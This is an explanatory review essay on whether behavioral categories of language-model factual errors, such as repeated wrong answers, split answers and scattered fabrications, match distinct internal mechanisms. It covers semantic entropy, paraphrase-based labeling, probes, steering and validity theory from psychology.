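# Do Behavioral Categories of Model Uncertainty Match Distinct Internal Mechanisms?

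## The question and the concepts it needs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, get some factual questions wrong, usually in the same fluent tone as when they are right. Researchers call these errors hallucinations, though they disagree about how much the word should cover. One way to sort the errors is to ask a model the same question many times and look at how its wrong answers vary. This method doesn't require access to the model's internals, and it doesn't show whether different patterns of error come from different internal processes.

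Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, asked Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, the same question thirty times. The question came from TriviaQA, a standard trivia collection: which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000? The model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and gave the correct answer, "Blaenavon", once. Another model might alternate between Caerleon and Cardiff, or name a new town at almost every attempt. We can call the repeated Caerleon a mistaken belief, the alternation confusion, and the string of different towns fabrication.

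Researchers have also found real examples of confusion and fabrication on other questions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, but the right answer is one. When they asked it to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew, it gave three wrong dates in three attempts. In a more extreme case from Orgad and colleagues, Mistral gave 22 different names when asked who wrote the 2013 novel *The Kill List*, and named the true author, Frederick Forsyth, once.

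The three names are working labels. "Mistaken belief" means only that most samples give the same wrong answer, and does not imply that a model has a mind. All three are behavioral categories, which an observer can define from outputs alone. A mechanistic category groups errors by how the model computed them. Replies such as "I don't know" are expressed uncertainty. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) separates expressed uncertainty from hallucination because such replies warn the reader that the model may be wrong.

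The pattern of wrong answers depends on both the model and the question. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) compared two models, LLaDA and Dream, on 347 questions that both had failed in all three samples. On 181 of these questions, LLaDA mostly repeated one wrong answer while Dream's answers were scattered. The reverse happened on 17. The question's difficulty therefore cannot fully explain the pattern, and something about the model must also matter. The counts are not enough to identify what that is, and Darshan and colleagues write that their two groups "do not imply distinct latent mechanisms".

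### From probabilities to answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. After the Welsh question it might put 0.6 on the token that begins "Caerleon" and 0.1 on the one that begins "Blaenavon". The probability of a whole answer *y* to a question *x* is the product of these steps:

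p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one, so a wordy answer tends to be less probable than a short one with the same meaning. Partly for this reason, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) warn in *U-Space* against treating the probability of a sequence as the reliability of an answer.

Entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, summarizes a set of probabilities as one number. Two answers at 50% each give 1 bit, twenty equally likely answers give 4.3 bits, and Mistral's 29-to-1 split over the Welsh towns gives about 0.2 bits. Semantic entropy applies the same formula to sampled answers after the researcher has grouped those that mean the same thing.

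Software can turn the probabilities into text in two ways. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step and gives essentially the same answer each time. Sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and only sampling reveals the three patterns. When sampling, the software divides each token's raw score by a temperature, T, before converting the scores to probabilities. A lower T makes the draw favor the probable tokens more strongly. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at T = 1 have probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31 at T = 0.5, and 0.55 and 0.45 at T = 2. An experimenter who lowers the temperature far enough can therefore make a case of confusion look like a mistaken belief without changing the model.

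### Reading and changing the computation

The model computes the probabilities by passing the question through a stack of layers. The open model Llama-3.1-8B has 32. For every token, the model keeps a vector of several thousand numbers, and each layer adds something to it. The value of this vector for one token after one layer is a hidden state. Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. Through attention, "Wales" and "Heritage Site" can affect the hidden state at the end of the question, which the model uses to compute the first token of its answer.

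A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from hidden states. The simplest kind is a single direction *w*, which gives a hidden state *h* the score wᵀh. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to separate Mistral's wrong TriviaQA answers from its right ones. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for perfect ranking. Their probe reached 0.71 on the last token of the response and 0.85 on the tokens of the answer itself (the "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut). A probe may therefore score poorly only because it was applied to the wrong token.

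In steering, researchers add a vector to a model's hidden states while it runs and check whether the output changes. The vector is often the mean difference, Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀, the average hidden state over examples with some property minus the average over examples without it. Braun and colleagues instead built their steering directions from words that express doubt and certainty, and found that steering along them could make a model hesitate even over simple questions.

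Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested three models on truthfulness and sentiment, and in every case the direction that made the best probe was not the best one for steering. This is partly because a good probe discounts directions along which examples of the same class already vary a lot, while the difference between the class means does not. Evidence that a label can be read from a hidden state is therefore not evidence that behavior can be changed through it, or vice versa.

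Hidden states encode many kinds of information in the same numbers. To separate them, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a much larger set. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers usually name it after the texts on which it is active, such as those containing Welsh place names. To suppress a feature, they set it to zero and let the model continue. If suppressing a feature that is active on unfamiliar names makes a model invent answers to questions about those names that it used to decline, then the feature played some part in making the model decline.

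Parametric knowledge is information that a model holds in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than in the prompt. A model uses parametric knowledge when it names Blaenavon unaided, but not when it copies the name from a pasted article. A model can hold a fact and still fail to retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that can say where the band Oasis played its first gig, the Boardwalk club, but fails when asked which famous band first played there. They count a fact as encoded if the model can usually supply it after reading the passage that led up to it in the source. They count it as known only if the model usually answers all four of their test questions correctly, two of which run in the reverse direction.

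### Four ways the categories could relate to mechanisms

The simplest possibility is that each category has its own mechanism. A mistaken belief would come from a wrong association in the weights, confusion from two associations of similar strength, and fabrication from a gap that the model fills with something of the right type, such as any Welsh town. Models do seem able to represent different kinds of uncertainty separately. Braun and colleagues compared hidden states on pairs of prompts that differed in whether they were ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, but didn't contain those words. When they mapped the differences onto the model's vocabulary, the difference for ambiguity favored "ambiguous" and the one for conflicting evidence favored "controversial". This supports the idea of one mechanism per category only indirectly, because those kinds of uncertainty describe why something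 is uncertain, and a model could distinguish all of them even if the spread of its wrong answers were unrelated to them.

A single category may also cover several mechanisms. A model that keeps giving the same wrong band for the Boardwalk club may never have encoded the fact, or may have encoded it but failed to recall it, and the samples could look identical. Calderon and colleagues found that recall was the larger problem in strong models. On their 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% but failed to recall 25–33% when they had to answer without intermediate reasoning. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports that the neurons that predict hallucination differ from one subject area to another, and concludes that the underlying mechanisms differ as well. Prediction alone does not establish this, since a neuron can predict an error without helping to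 produce it.

Conversely, one mechanism could produce several categories. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates hallucinations that rely on the model's associations with the subject of the question from those that do not, and suggests that the first kind may follow much the same internal process as correct recall. Caerleon has famous Roman remains, so a model could plausibly answer "Caerleon" through the same process that would otherwise produce "Blaenavon". The samples from this process would show a mistaken belief if one such association dominated, and confusion if two were equally strong.

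Kalai and colleagues offer a different sort of unity, a shared cause in training. They prove that a model's rate of generating errors is at least roughly twice its rate of misclassifying statements as valid or invalid, whatever the errors look like. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, we should expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions after pretraining. But training could still build several mechanisms that produce errors for the same statistical reason.

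Alternatively, there may be no internal boundaries between the categories. Orgad and colleagues class an error as "consistently incorrect" when the same wrong answer fills at least half of the samples, so 16 of 30 qualifies and 14 does not. The model need not differ internally between those two cases. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) defines four categories by setting thresholds on two continuous scores, one for agreement between samples and one for token probability, and makes no claim about internal mechanisms. Such categories can be useful for choosing a detector even if the errors form a continuum.

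Which of the four holds may depend in part on how finely one divides mechanisms. Craver, in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argues that convention unavoidably plays a part in deciding when two mechanisms are of the same type. Recalling the right town and recalling a wrong one might count as one mechanism because they use the same layers, or as two because they start from different associations. A claim that categories match mechanisms needs a rule for deciding such cases before the experiment. Without one, the claim has weak construct validity, meaning that the measure may not capture what its users say it measures.

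### What depends on the answer

If each category had its own mechanism, a developer could sample a model a few times and choose a remedy from the pattern of answers. Orgad and colleagues suggest something close to this. For consistently incorrect answers, they propose retrieving outside documents, or resampling and choosing the answer that a probe ranks highest. But the right remedy depends on the cause, and a developer cannot determine the cause from a repeated wrong answer alone. Calderon and colleagues recommend larger models or broader training data for facts that a model never encoded, and later-stage training for facts that it cannot recall. Letting the model reason before it answered also recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that it did not know directly.

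Rewording the question is a simple way to learn more about an error. Kim and colleagues call an error a semantic illusion if the model answers correctly under some rephrasing, instruction or sampling setting, and a confabulation if it gives a confident wrong answer to every variant. (Chauhan uses "confabulation" to mean nearly the opposite: low-probability answers that change from sample to sample.) In tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, 62% of errors were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. Seven methods that rely on uncertainty signals corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, compared with 4% of the confabulations. Methods that bring in external knowledge corrected more of the confabulations, but still only about a fifth.

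Abstention, where a model declines to answer, is appropriate when the model cannot reach a correct answer. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell from 36% to 4% of errors and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. Kalai and colleagues argue that models do not abstain unprompted partly because most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models toward "unknown" and raised abstention by 18–44 percentage points where the model's wrong answers had varied across samples, but by only 2–5 points where the model had kept repeating the same one.

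Errors that a model repeats consistently are hard for monitors to catch. A monitor that reads hidden states can catch an error only if those states differ from the ones behind correct answers, and they may differ little if the model recalls wrong answers in the same way as right ones. Kim and colleagues found that internal signals detected confabulations best among the uncertainty signals they compared. But when Chauhan tested unanswerable questions to which models gave confident, repeatable fabrications, detectors that used only outputs did little better than guessing, and so did a probe on the final layer of Llama-3-8B. A probe on an intermediate layer found a weak signal, so the final-layer result does not show that the errors were indistinguishable throughout the model.

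## Labeling errors from the model's answers

To test whether categories of error match internal mechanisms, researchers first need labeled errors. They usually base the labels on whether the model's answer changes, either when they randomly sample many answers to the same wording of a question or when they reword the question. The two procedures often give the same error different labels, and they have led researchers to use "confabulation" in two nearly opposite senses.

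### Asking the same question thirty times

Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities as they are. They chose 30 because further samples hardly raised the share of questions that the model got right at least once. Simhi and colleagues (2024) had already used repeated samples to judge whether a model knows an answer. Orgad and colleagues also wanted to describe the wrong answers, so they recorded how many different answers each question drew, how often the correct one came up, and how often the most common wrong one did. From these counts they defined five types:

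- Type A, "refuses to answer": the model declines in at least 15 of the 30 samples.
- Type B, "consistently correct": at least 15 samples are correct. In B1 all of them are, and in B2 the model occasionally errs.
- Type C, "consistently incorrect": the same wrong answer appears at least 15 times. In C1 the correct answer never appears, and in C2 it appears at least once.
- Type D, "two competing": the correct answer and a wrong answer each appear at least five times, and their counts differ by five or less.
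- Type E, "many answers": the samples contain more than ten different answers. In E1 none of them is correct, and in E2 at least one is.

Type B counts as an error type because a model that is right 20 times out of 30 is still wrong ten times, and a user normally sees only one answer. Together the types cover 96% of the errors that Mistral-7B-Instruct made on TriviaQA. Not every type applies to every task. In Winobias, the model has to choose which of two professions a pronoun refers to, so type E can't occur.

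Type C most closely matches a mistaken belief, type D confusion, and type E fabrication. The match is poorest for type D, because one of its two competing answers must be correct. The working category of confusion requires only that the samples split between a few answers, all of which may be wrong. If a model's samples split between two wrong answers, at least half of them must give the same answer, which makes the error type C. DeepSeek-V3's error would be type C for this reason, since it answered "2" or "3" when the right number of Ds was one. If a model gives three wrong answers 12, 10 and 8 times, its error fits none of the types.

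On every type D question, the model produces the right answer at least five times in 30, so it evidently can retrieve or guess that answer. A study that uses type D to examine confusion would therefore exclude cases where the model is split between two wrong answers, and the model may be doing something different in those cases.

### Semantic entropy

Counting different answers requires a rule for when two answers are the same. Orgad and colleagues extracted a short answer from each longer reply, partly by matching text and partly with a language model. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) grouped whole sentences by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, given the question. For example, "Paris" implies that the capital of France is Paris only when it is read as a reply to "What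 is the capital of France?" They used GPT-3.5 to judge these implications, and its decisions agreed well with those of human raters. They compared each new answer with one member of every existing group and started a new group if none matched.

Semantic entropy is then the entropy of the groups:

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability that an answer falls in group *c*. Researchers who can see the model's token probabilities can add up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each group and rescale the totals to sum to one. Without these probabilities, they use the share of samples in each group. Farquhar and colleagues found that this simpler "discrete" version worked about as well. Their paper uses natural logarithms, so one bit equals 0.69 in its units.

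We can compute the discrete version by hand for three sets of 30 samples. If the samples split evenly between two answers, each group has a share of one half:

SE = −2 × ½ ln ½ = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

If all 30 answers differ, each group has a share of one thirtieth:

SE = −30 × (1/30) ln (1/30) = ln 30 ≈ 3.40

If 27 samples agree and the other three are stray answers, different from the majority and from each other:

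SE = −0.9 ln 0.9 − 3 × (1/30) ln (1/30) ≈ 0.095 + 0.340 ≈ 0.43

The formula uses only the sizes of the groups, so entropy alone can't distinguish a mistaken belief from reliable knowledge. If the 27 matching answers to the question about the Welsh town are "Blaenavon", the model is almost always right, and if they are "Caerleon", it shows a mistaken belief, but the entropy is 0.43 in both cases. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not cover consistent errors, which they think have different causes, such as training on common misconceptions.

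The method still predicts errors fairly well. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy computed without grouping reached 0.69, as did a classifier trained on the model's final hidden state. The tests counted all wrong answers, including the consistent errors that the method cannot catch. Farquhar and colleagues infer from the method's success that arbitrary errors are a principal category of the mistakes models make. That is plausible for the models they tested (versions of LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral), but the inference is indirect because they did not sort the errors one by one.

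The grouping step can go wrong. In one of their examples, LLaMA 2 Chat 70B gave the launch date of BSkyB's digital television service twice as "1 October 1998" and once as "1998". The grouping step counted these as two meanings, so the entropy over the three answers is 0.64, close to that of an even split. A researcher who labeled this question from the entropy would record the model as confused, even though its answers differed only in precision.

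The maximum entropy also depends on the number of samples. Thirty different answers give an entropy of 3.40, but ten, the number Farquhar and colleagues used for short questions, give only 2.30. For biographies written by GPT-4, they broke the text into 150 factual claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers per question. With the original claim, that makes four answers and a maximum entropy of 1.39. A threshold that separates fabrication from confusion in one of these set-ups would therefore be meaningless in another. Farquhar and colleagues also restricted sampling to the more probable tokens, which removes some of the rare answers.

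### Errors that fit two types, or none

Suppose that Mistral had answered "Caerleon" 15 times and named a different wrong town in each of the other 15 samples. The error would be type C because the repeated answer fills half of the samples, and also type E because there are 16 different answers. Its semantic entropy would be about 2.05, close to that of eight equally likely answers, although the two distributions are very different.

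The overlap extends beyond this case. A wrong answer that appears 15 to 20 times leaves room for ten or more others, so a question anywhere in that range can satisfy both definitions. Orgad and colleagues allowed this intentionally, writing that forcing each error into a single category would make their findings less general. They trained a separate probe for each type against all the rest, so an error with two labels caused no technical difficulty.

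The paper's own example of type D has the same property. When asked for the only letter that appears in no US state's name, Mistral answered "Q" (correct) 15 times and "X" 15 times. Each answer makes up half of the samples, so the question also meets the stated thresholds for both consistently correct and consistently incorrect. The table below applies the thresholds to this case and several invented ones.

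| Thirty samples | Semantic entropy | Type in Orgad and colleagues | Working category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 correct, 3 stray answers | 0.43 | B | none (usually right) |
| 27 of one wrong answer, 3 stray wrong answers | 0.43 | C | mistaken belief |
| 15 correct, 15 of one wrong answer | 0.69 | B, C and D | confusion |
| 12, 10 and 8 of three wrong answers | 1.09 | none | confusion |
| 15 of one wrong answer, 15 different wrong answers | 2.05 | C and E | unclear |
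| 5 correct, 5 of one wrong answer, 20 different wrong answers | 2.86 | D and E | unclear |
| 30 different wrong answers | 3.40 | E | fabrication |

Overlap is a more serious problem for a comparison with mechanisms than it was for the probes. If the same questions are in two groups, any internal difference between the groups will look smaller than it is. Researchers can drop those questions or decide in advance which label takes priority, but either choice changes which errors they compare.

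Chance also makes labels less consistent near a threshold. Suppose the true probability that a model answers "Caerleon" is exactly one half. In 30 samples, the answer will appear at least 15 times about 57% of the time. If two researchers each draw their own 30 samples, they will disagree about whether the question is type C almost half the time, even though neither has made a mistake and the model has not changed.

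In *Bold Claims or Self-Doubt?*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers per question and labeled the model's "belief state" as "confident" if all ten agreed and "uncertain" if the most common answer appeared fewer than five times. They discarded questions where it appeared five to nine times, so they didn't have to label borderline cases. For one model, Gemma-2-9b-it, they report that counts of six to eight were relatively rare, and they take this as a sign that models tend to be either confident or uncertain. But their classifier became better at telling the two states apart when they moved the thresholds further apart. We would expect this if the states were the two ends of a continuum, because a wider gap removes the hardest cases.

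The rule also never labels a question uncertain when the model's ten answers split between two options, the simplest form of confusion, because one option must appear at least five times. The uncertain class therefore mixes fabrications with splits among three or more answers.

Even so, the labels predict how models behave outside the samples that define them. Zhang and colleagues had four models choose between the true answer and their own earlier wrong answer. The models picked the wrong answer 73–86% of the time when they had been confident, and 47–51% of the time when they had been uncertain, about what guessing would give.

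### Rewording the question

Repeated sampling keeps the wording fixed, so it cannot show whether an error depends on the wording. A model might answer "Caerleon" 30 times to one version of the question and "Blaenavon" to another. Kim and colleagues designed their labels to account for this. They start with questions that a model answers wrongly in their original form, then collect more answers under test conditions that each combine a paraphrase, an instruction and a decoding setting. They assign one label per question. The error is a semantic illusion if the model answers correctly under any condition, and a confabulation if it gives a confident wrong answer under every condition. The question counts as expressed uncertainty if the model never answers correctly but declines or states doubt under at least one condition.

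The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people tend to answer "two", even if they know the ark was Noah's. Here, a model's answer counts as confident if it contains no statement of doubt, whatever probability the model gave it.

Each question had 30 paraphrases, three instructions that asked for a short answer, and five decoding settings. Crossing all of them would give 450 answers per question. Because a paraphrase could give the answer away, Kim and colleagues checked whether the paraphrases made the correct answer more probable than the original question did. On average, they made almost no difference for either semantic illusions or confabulations, so the correct answers that appeared under rewording were probably not due to hints.

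For the median semantic illusion, Gemma 3 12B answered about five of the 30 paraphrases correctly (17%) and Llama 3.1 8B about four (13%). Because the models usually get such questions wrong, repeated sampling alone could mislabel many of them as mistaken beliefs.

To find out how many paraphrases a researcher needs, Kim and colleagues drew smaller sets from their pool of 30 and compared the labels with those from the full pool. With about ten paraphrases, agreement reached a Cohen's κ of roughly 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. As they added paraphrases, the share of confabulations relabelled as semantic illusions levelled off in the range of 18–24%. The labels were also more consistent than the answers across decoding conditions. Llama's responses had identical text only 34% of the time, but their labels agreed 85% of the time. For routine use, they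 recommend about ten paraphrases with greedy or low-temperature decoding.

More testing can still change the labels. A single correct answer makes a question a semantic illusion, and no later failure can reverse that. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the number of confabulations as an upper bound on the number of facts that a model cannot reach. If a model had an independent 1% chance of answering a question correctly under each condition, it would have about a 10% chance of at least one correct answer in 10 attempts and about a 99% chance in 450. The κ of 0.8 suggests that most questions are not this sensitive to the number of attempts, at least between 10 and 30 paraphrases.

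### One added instruction

A fourth instruction had a much larger effect. It asked for the most likely answer and added, "If uncertain, say: I don't know." This cut confabulations from 36% to 4% of errors. Most of them moved into the expressed uncertainty category, while the share of semantic illusions barely changed.

Under the definitions, a single "I don't know" among hundreds of answers is enough to relabel a question, provided that no answer was correct. The figures therefore show only that the models declined at least once on most of these questions when invited to, not that they usually would. A question can be labeled as expressed uncertainty even if the model gave a confident wrong answer to the original wording.

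The number of confabulations fell when the test included an extra instruction, even though the models hadn't changed. This is a reason for caution about mechanisms. If the label "confabulation" describes how a model processes a question, then most of the original labels were wrong. If it describes the model and the test together, there may be no single mechanism to find. Kim and colleagues take the second view, and call the labels "operational diagnostics, not intrinsic model properties".

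### Which signals suit which errors

Kim and colleagues used their labels to re-examine 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, on questions from TriviaQA and from SimpleQA, another collection of short factual questions. Some methods intervene while the model generates an answer. ActLCD, for instance, contrasts the outputs of different layers. Others check a finished answer, as SelfCheckGPT does by comparing it with more answers sampled from the model. Three use outside knowledge.

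Seven of the 14 methods rely on some measure of uncertainty. Kim and colleagues grouped these by where the measure comes from:

- Verbal signals, which come from doubt expressed in the output, were best at detecting expressed uncertainty and worst at detecting confabulations. The second result follows from the definition, since a confabulation contains no words of doubt.
- Semantic signals, which come from agreement between samples, led to the most corrections of semantic illusions. On those questions the model sometimes gives the right answer, so there is disagreement to detect and a correct answer to choose.
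- Latent signals, which come from internal states, were the best of the three for confabulations, and detected them better than semantic illusions however many paraphrases went into the labels.

The result for latent signals is the most relevant here because it suggests that a confident and persistent error can still leave a trace inside the model. However, it rests on only seven methods. Two are in the verbal group, three in the semantic group and four in the latent group, with two methods belonging to more than one group. Performance also varied widely between methods. They missed 34% of confabulations on average, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points.

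When Kim and colleagues relabeled the questions with the "I don't know" instruction included, the average miss rate for confabulations rose from 34% to 50%, while the rate for semantic illusions stayed at 36%. The detection methods saw only the original questions and never the labels, so the increase came from the relabeling. The confabulation class had shrunk to the errors that the models asserted even when allowed to decline, and those were harder to detect. How well a detector appears to catch confabulations therefore depends partly on the instructions used in labeling.

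Detectors can also look better than they are if researchers pool the labels and count every incorrect response as a hallucination. Under both labeling schemes, the uncertainty-based methods gave their highest hallucination scores to cases of expressed uncertainty and missed them least often. On a pooled benchmark, flagging one of these cases counts as a correct detection, although the model may already have expressed doubt in its answer.

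Methods that intervene during generation corrected a small number of confabulations, which would be unexpected if the model lacked the knowledge. Kim and colleagues suggest that these methods might draw on knowledge that no prompt can elicit, but they leave the question open. They offer a simpler explanation for one method, NoVo, which ranks a list of candidate answers that may already include the right one.

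### Is the argument circular?

The failure of prompt-based methods to fix confabulations may simply follow from defining a confabulation as an error that no rewording fixes. Kim and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that they used the rewordings only to assign the labels and never gave them to the methods. The gap in correction rates also appeared for methods that do no paraphrasing, including ones that change the decoding or read internal states. They conclude that the labels predict which interventions will work, rather than merely restating their definition.

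The reply answers the objection as stated, but a weaker form of the objection remains. In the tests, a model sometimes gives the right answer to a semantic illusion but never to a confabulation, so almost any intervention that disturbs the output is more likely to produce the right answer for a semantic illusion. We would see the same gap if errors lay on a single scale of how close the model is to giving the right answer, with the two labels marking regions of that scale. The gap is therefore good evidence that the labels help in choosing a remedy, but much weaker evidence that the errors have different mechanisms.

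### Two opposite meanings of "confabulation"

Farquhar and colleagues define a confabulation as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed for sampling. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D, in response to identical instructions. An error that the model repeats consistently is not a confabulation under this definition.

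Kim and colleagues use the word for errors that survive every change of wording, instruction and decoding. By their definition, the sotorasib error would be a semantic illusion, because the model can produce the right answer. The two papers define the word differently although they share an author, Yarin Gal of the University of Oxford. The table shows how the two papers' definitions classify four patterns of wrong answers, assuming the model never expresses doubt.

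| The model's answers | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong, depending on the seed | confabulation | semantic illusion |
| A different wrong answer at each attempt, never right | confabulation | confabulation |
| The same wrong answer under every wording | excluded as a consistent error | confabulation |
| The same wrong answer to one wording, the right answer to another | excluded as a consistent error | semantic illusion |

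The second row, where the model fabricates and never gives the correct answer, is the only one where the definitions agree that the error is a confabulation. Under Kim and colleagues' definition, a confabulation can be either a fabrication or a mistaken belief, because the definition depends on whether the model is ever right and not on whether its wrong answers match.

Both senses of "confabulation" are in current use. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* applies the word to answers that are arbitrary or inconsistent across samples, and gives "fabrication" as another name for them. A third sense comes from clinical psychology. *The Character of Confabulation* borrows a distinction between spontaneous and provoked confabulations from a 1987 study of patients with Korsakoff's syndrome and Alzheimer's disease. Spontaneous confabulations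 are confident and elaborate, while provoked ones are brief wrong answers to direct questions. The paper measures token-level entropy, the amount of elaboration, and the gap between the model's stated and actual confidence, but not whether an error persists after rewording.

The labels in that work depended heavily on whether the model's reasoning was switched on. On TriviaQA questions, a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, refused to answer 69% of the time with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it attempted every question and confabulated on 66% of them, while its accuracy rose from 3% to 17%. A researcher labeling the same questions in both modes would have recorded mostly expressed uncertainty with reasoning off and mostly confident errors with it on. The experiment covered only 200 generations from one model.

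Older papers don't settle how to define these terms. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 researchers who had first-authored such papers. All but one thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

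The disagreement over "confabulation" is more than verbal, because the two groups attribute different kinds of error to the same cause, missing knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues describe the arbitrary errors they detect as "caused by a lack of LLM knowledge". Kim and colleagues hypothesize that persistent errors arise because the relevant memory is absent or inaccessible. Like Farquhar and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues suspect that scattered answers reflect missing knowledge, but they suspect that repeated answers reflect false statements or misleading correlations in the training data.

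These explanations can all be true of some errors. A model that lacks a fact might make a new guess each time, or it might give the same plausible guess however the question is worded. If missing knowledge can lead to either pattern, the pattern does not identify the cause. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify from the outside whether a model never learned a fact or stored it but cannot retrieve it.

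## Deciding what would count as a match

Any two groups of errors will probably differ in some way inside the model, so researchers who suspect that fabrication has its own mechanism need to decide before they look which differences would support their claim and which results would refute it. Psychologists have long faced a similar problem with tests of attributes they cannot observe directly, such as anxiety and intelligence.

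### Construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. A researcher who only wants to predict sweating needs no more than that correlation and a description of the experiment. If she claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, she has to deal with rival interpretations, such as that it measures academic ambition and ambitious students sweat more over a failed exam. The absence of a correlation can help rule out a rival. In the example, the scores correlate with other people's ratings of how tense the students are, but hardly at all with the students' vocational aims, so ambition is an unlikely explanation.

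Proneness to anxiety is a construct, an attribute that researchers postulate to explain test scores. Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to observations. They argue that validating a measure of a construct requires such a network, and that a researcher whose predictions keep failing must give up the claim that the test measures the construct.

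Saying that "the model was in a fabrication state" requires such a network, unlike saying that it gave 20 different answers, which only describes its outputs. The network might include the predictions that the state occurs mainly for facts that are rare in the training data, is present before the model starts its answer, and persists when someone rewords the question. Alternatively, the fabrication label may only reflect how many answers a question allows. A model that knows nothing relevant can give hundreds of different birthdays but only seven continents. If fabrication is a real internal state, it should also occur on questions about continents, even though the sampled answers would look more like confusion.

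Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, ask for two kinds of evidence. One is convergent evidence, which is agreement between different methods of measuring the same attribute. If researchers label the same errors from two batches of 30 samples, agreement between the batches shows only that the method is reliable. Agreement between labels from resampling and labels from rewording would be better evidence that both methods measure something real.

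Discriminant evidence shows that a measure does not correlate too strongly with measures of other things. Campbell and Fiske describe a classic failure, a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its subtests correlated at 0.23–0.31 with one another, but at 0.31–0.48 with the corresponding subtests of general mental alertness. A shared method can also produce misleading agreement. In another study they discuss, classmates' ratings of children's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

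A probe for fabrication could fail in the same way as the social intelligence test. If the probe's score correlates with question difficulty as strongly as with the fabrication label, we have no reason to call it a fabrication probe.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this account, correlations like those above don't make a measure valid. Bathroom scales predict height fairly well, because tall people tend to be heavier, but they don't measure height. Borsboom and colleagues want researchers to study how the attribute affects the score.

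On this account, something inside the model must differ between questions and cause the answers to scatter. A flat probability distribution over answers trivially meets this condition, because it is inside the model and causes sampled answers to scatter, but citing it only restates the behavioral label. A substantive claim would name an earlier cause, such as a failure to retrieve anything about the subject of the question, and show that it flattens the distribution.

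### Double dissociation

In neuropsychology, a double dissociation is standard evidence that two abilities depend on different processes. One injury disturbs the first ability but spares the second, and another injury does the reverse. Paulesu, Shallice and colleagues (2017), in *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?*, describe JB, who had a tumor removed from the left side of her brain at the age of 24. Afterwards she could repeat only two or three spoken words or digits, but her speech, comprehension and verbal long-term memory were normal. The amnesic patient H.M. could repeat a string of digits of normal length but formed almost no lasting memories.

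JB's case alone would leave open the possibility that repeating digits is simply more demanding, so that any damage affects it first. H.M. makes that explanation hard to maintain. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives the logic as a short proof. Suppose that a single process *p* determines both measures,

C = f(p) and D = g(p),

and that neither measure falls when *p* rises. If C is higher in condition 2 than in condition 1, then *p* must be higher in condition 2. If D is lower in condition 2, then *p* must be lower there. Both cannot be true, so a single process of this kind cannot explain the results.

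The proof assumes that the differences are real. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (2022) built a neural network with only one mechanism and still found apparent double dissociations, which they attribute to the ordinary tails of a bell curve. A researcher who tries hundreds of interventions on a language model and reports the most striking pair could likewise mistake chance variation for evidence of separate mechanisms.

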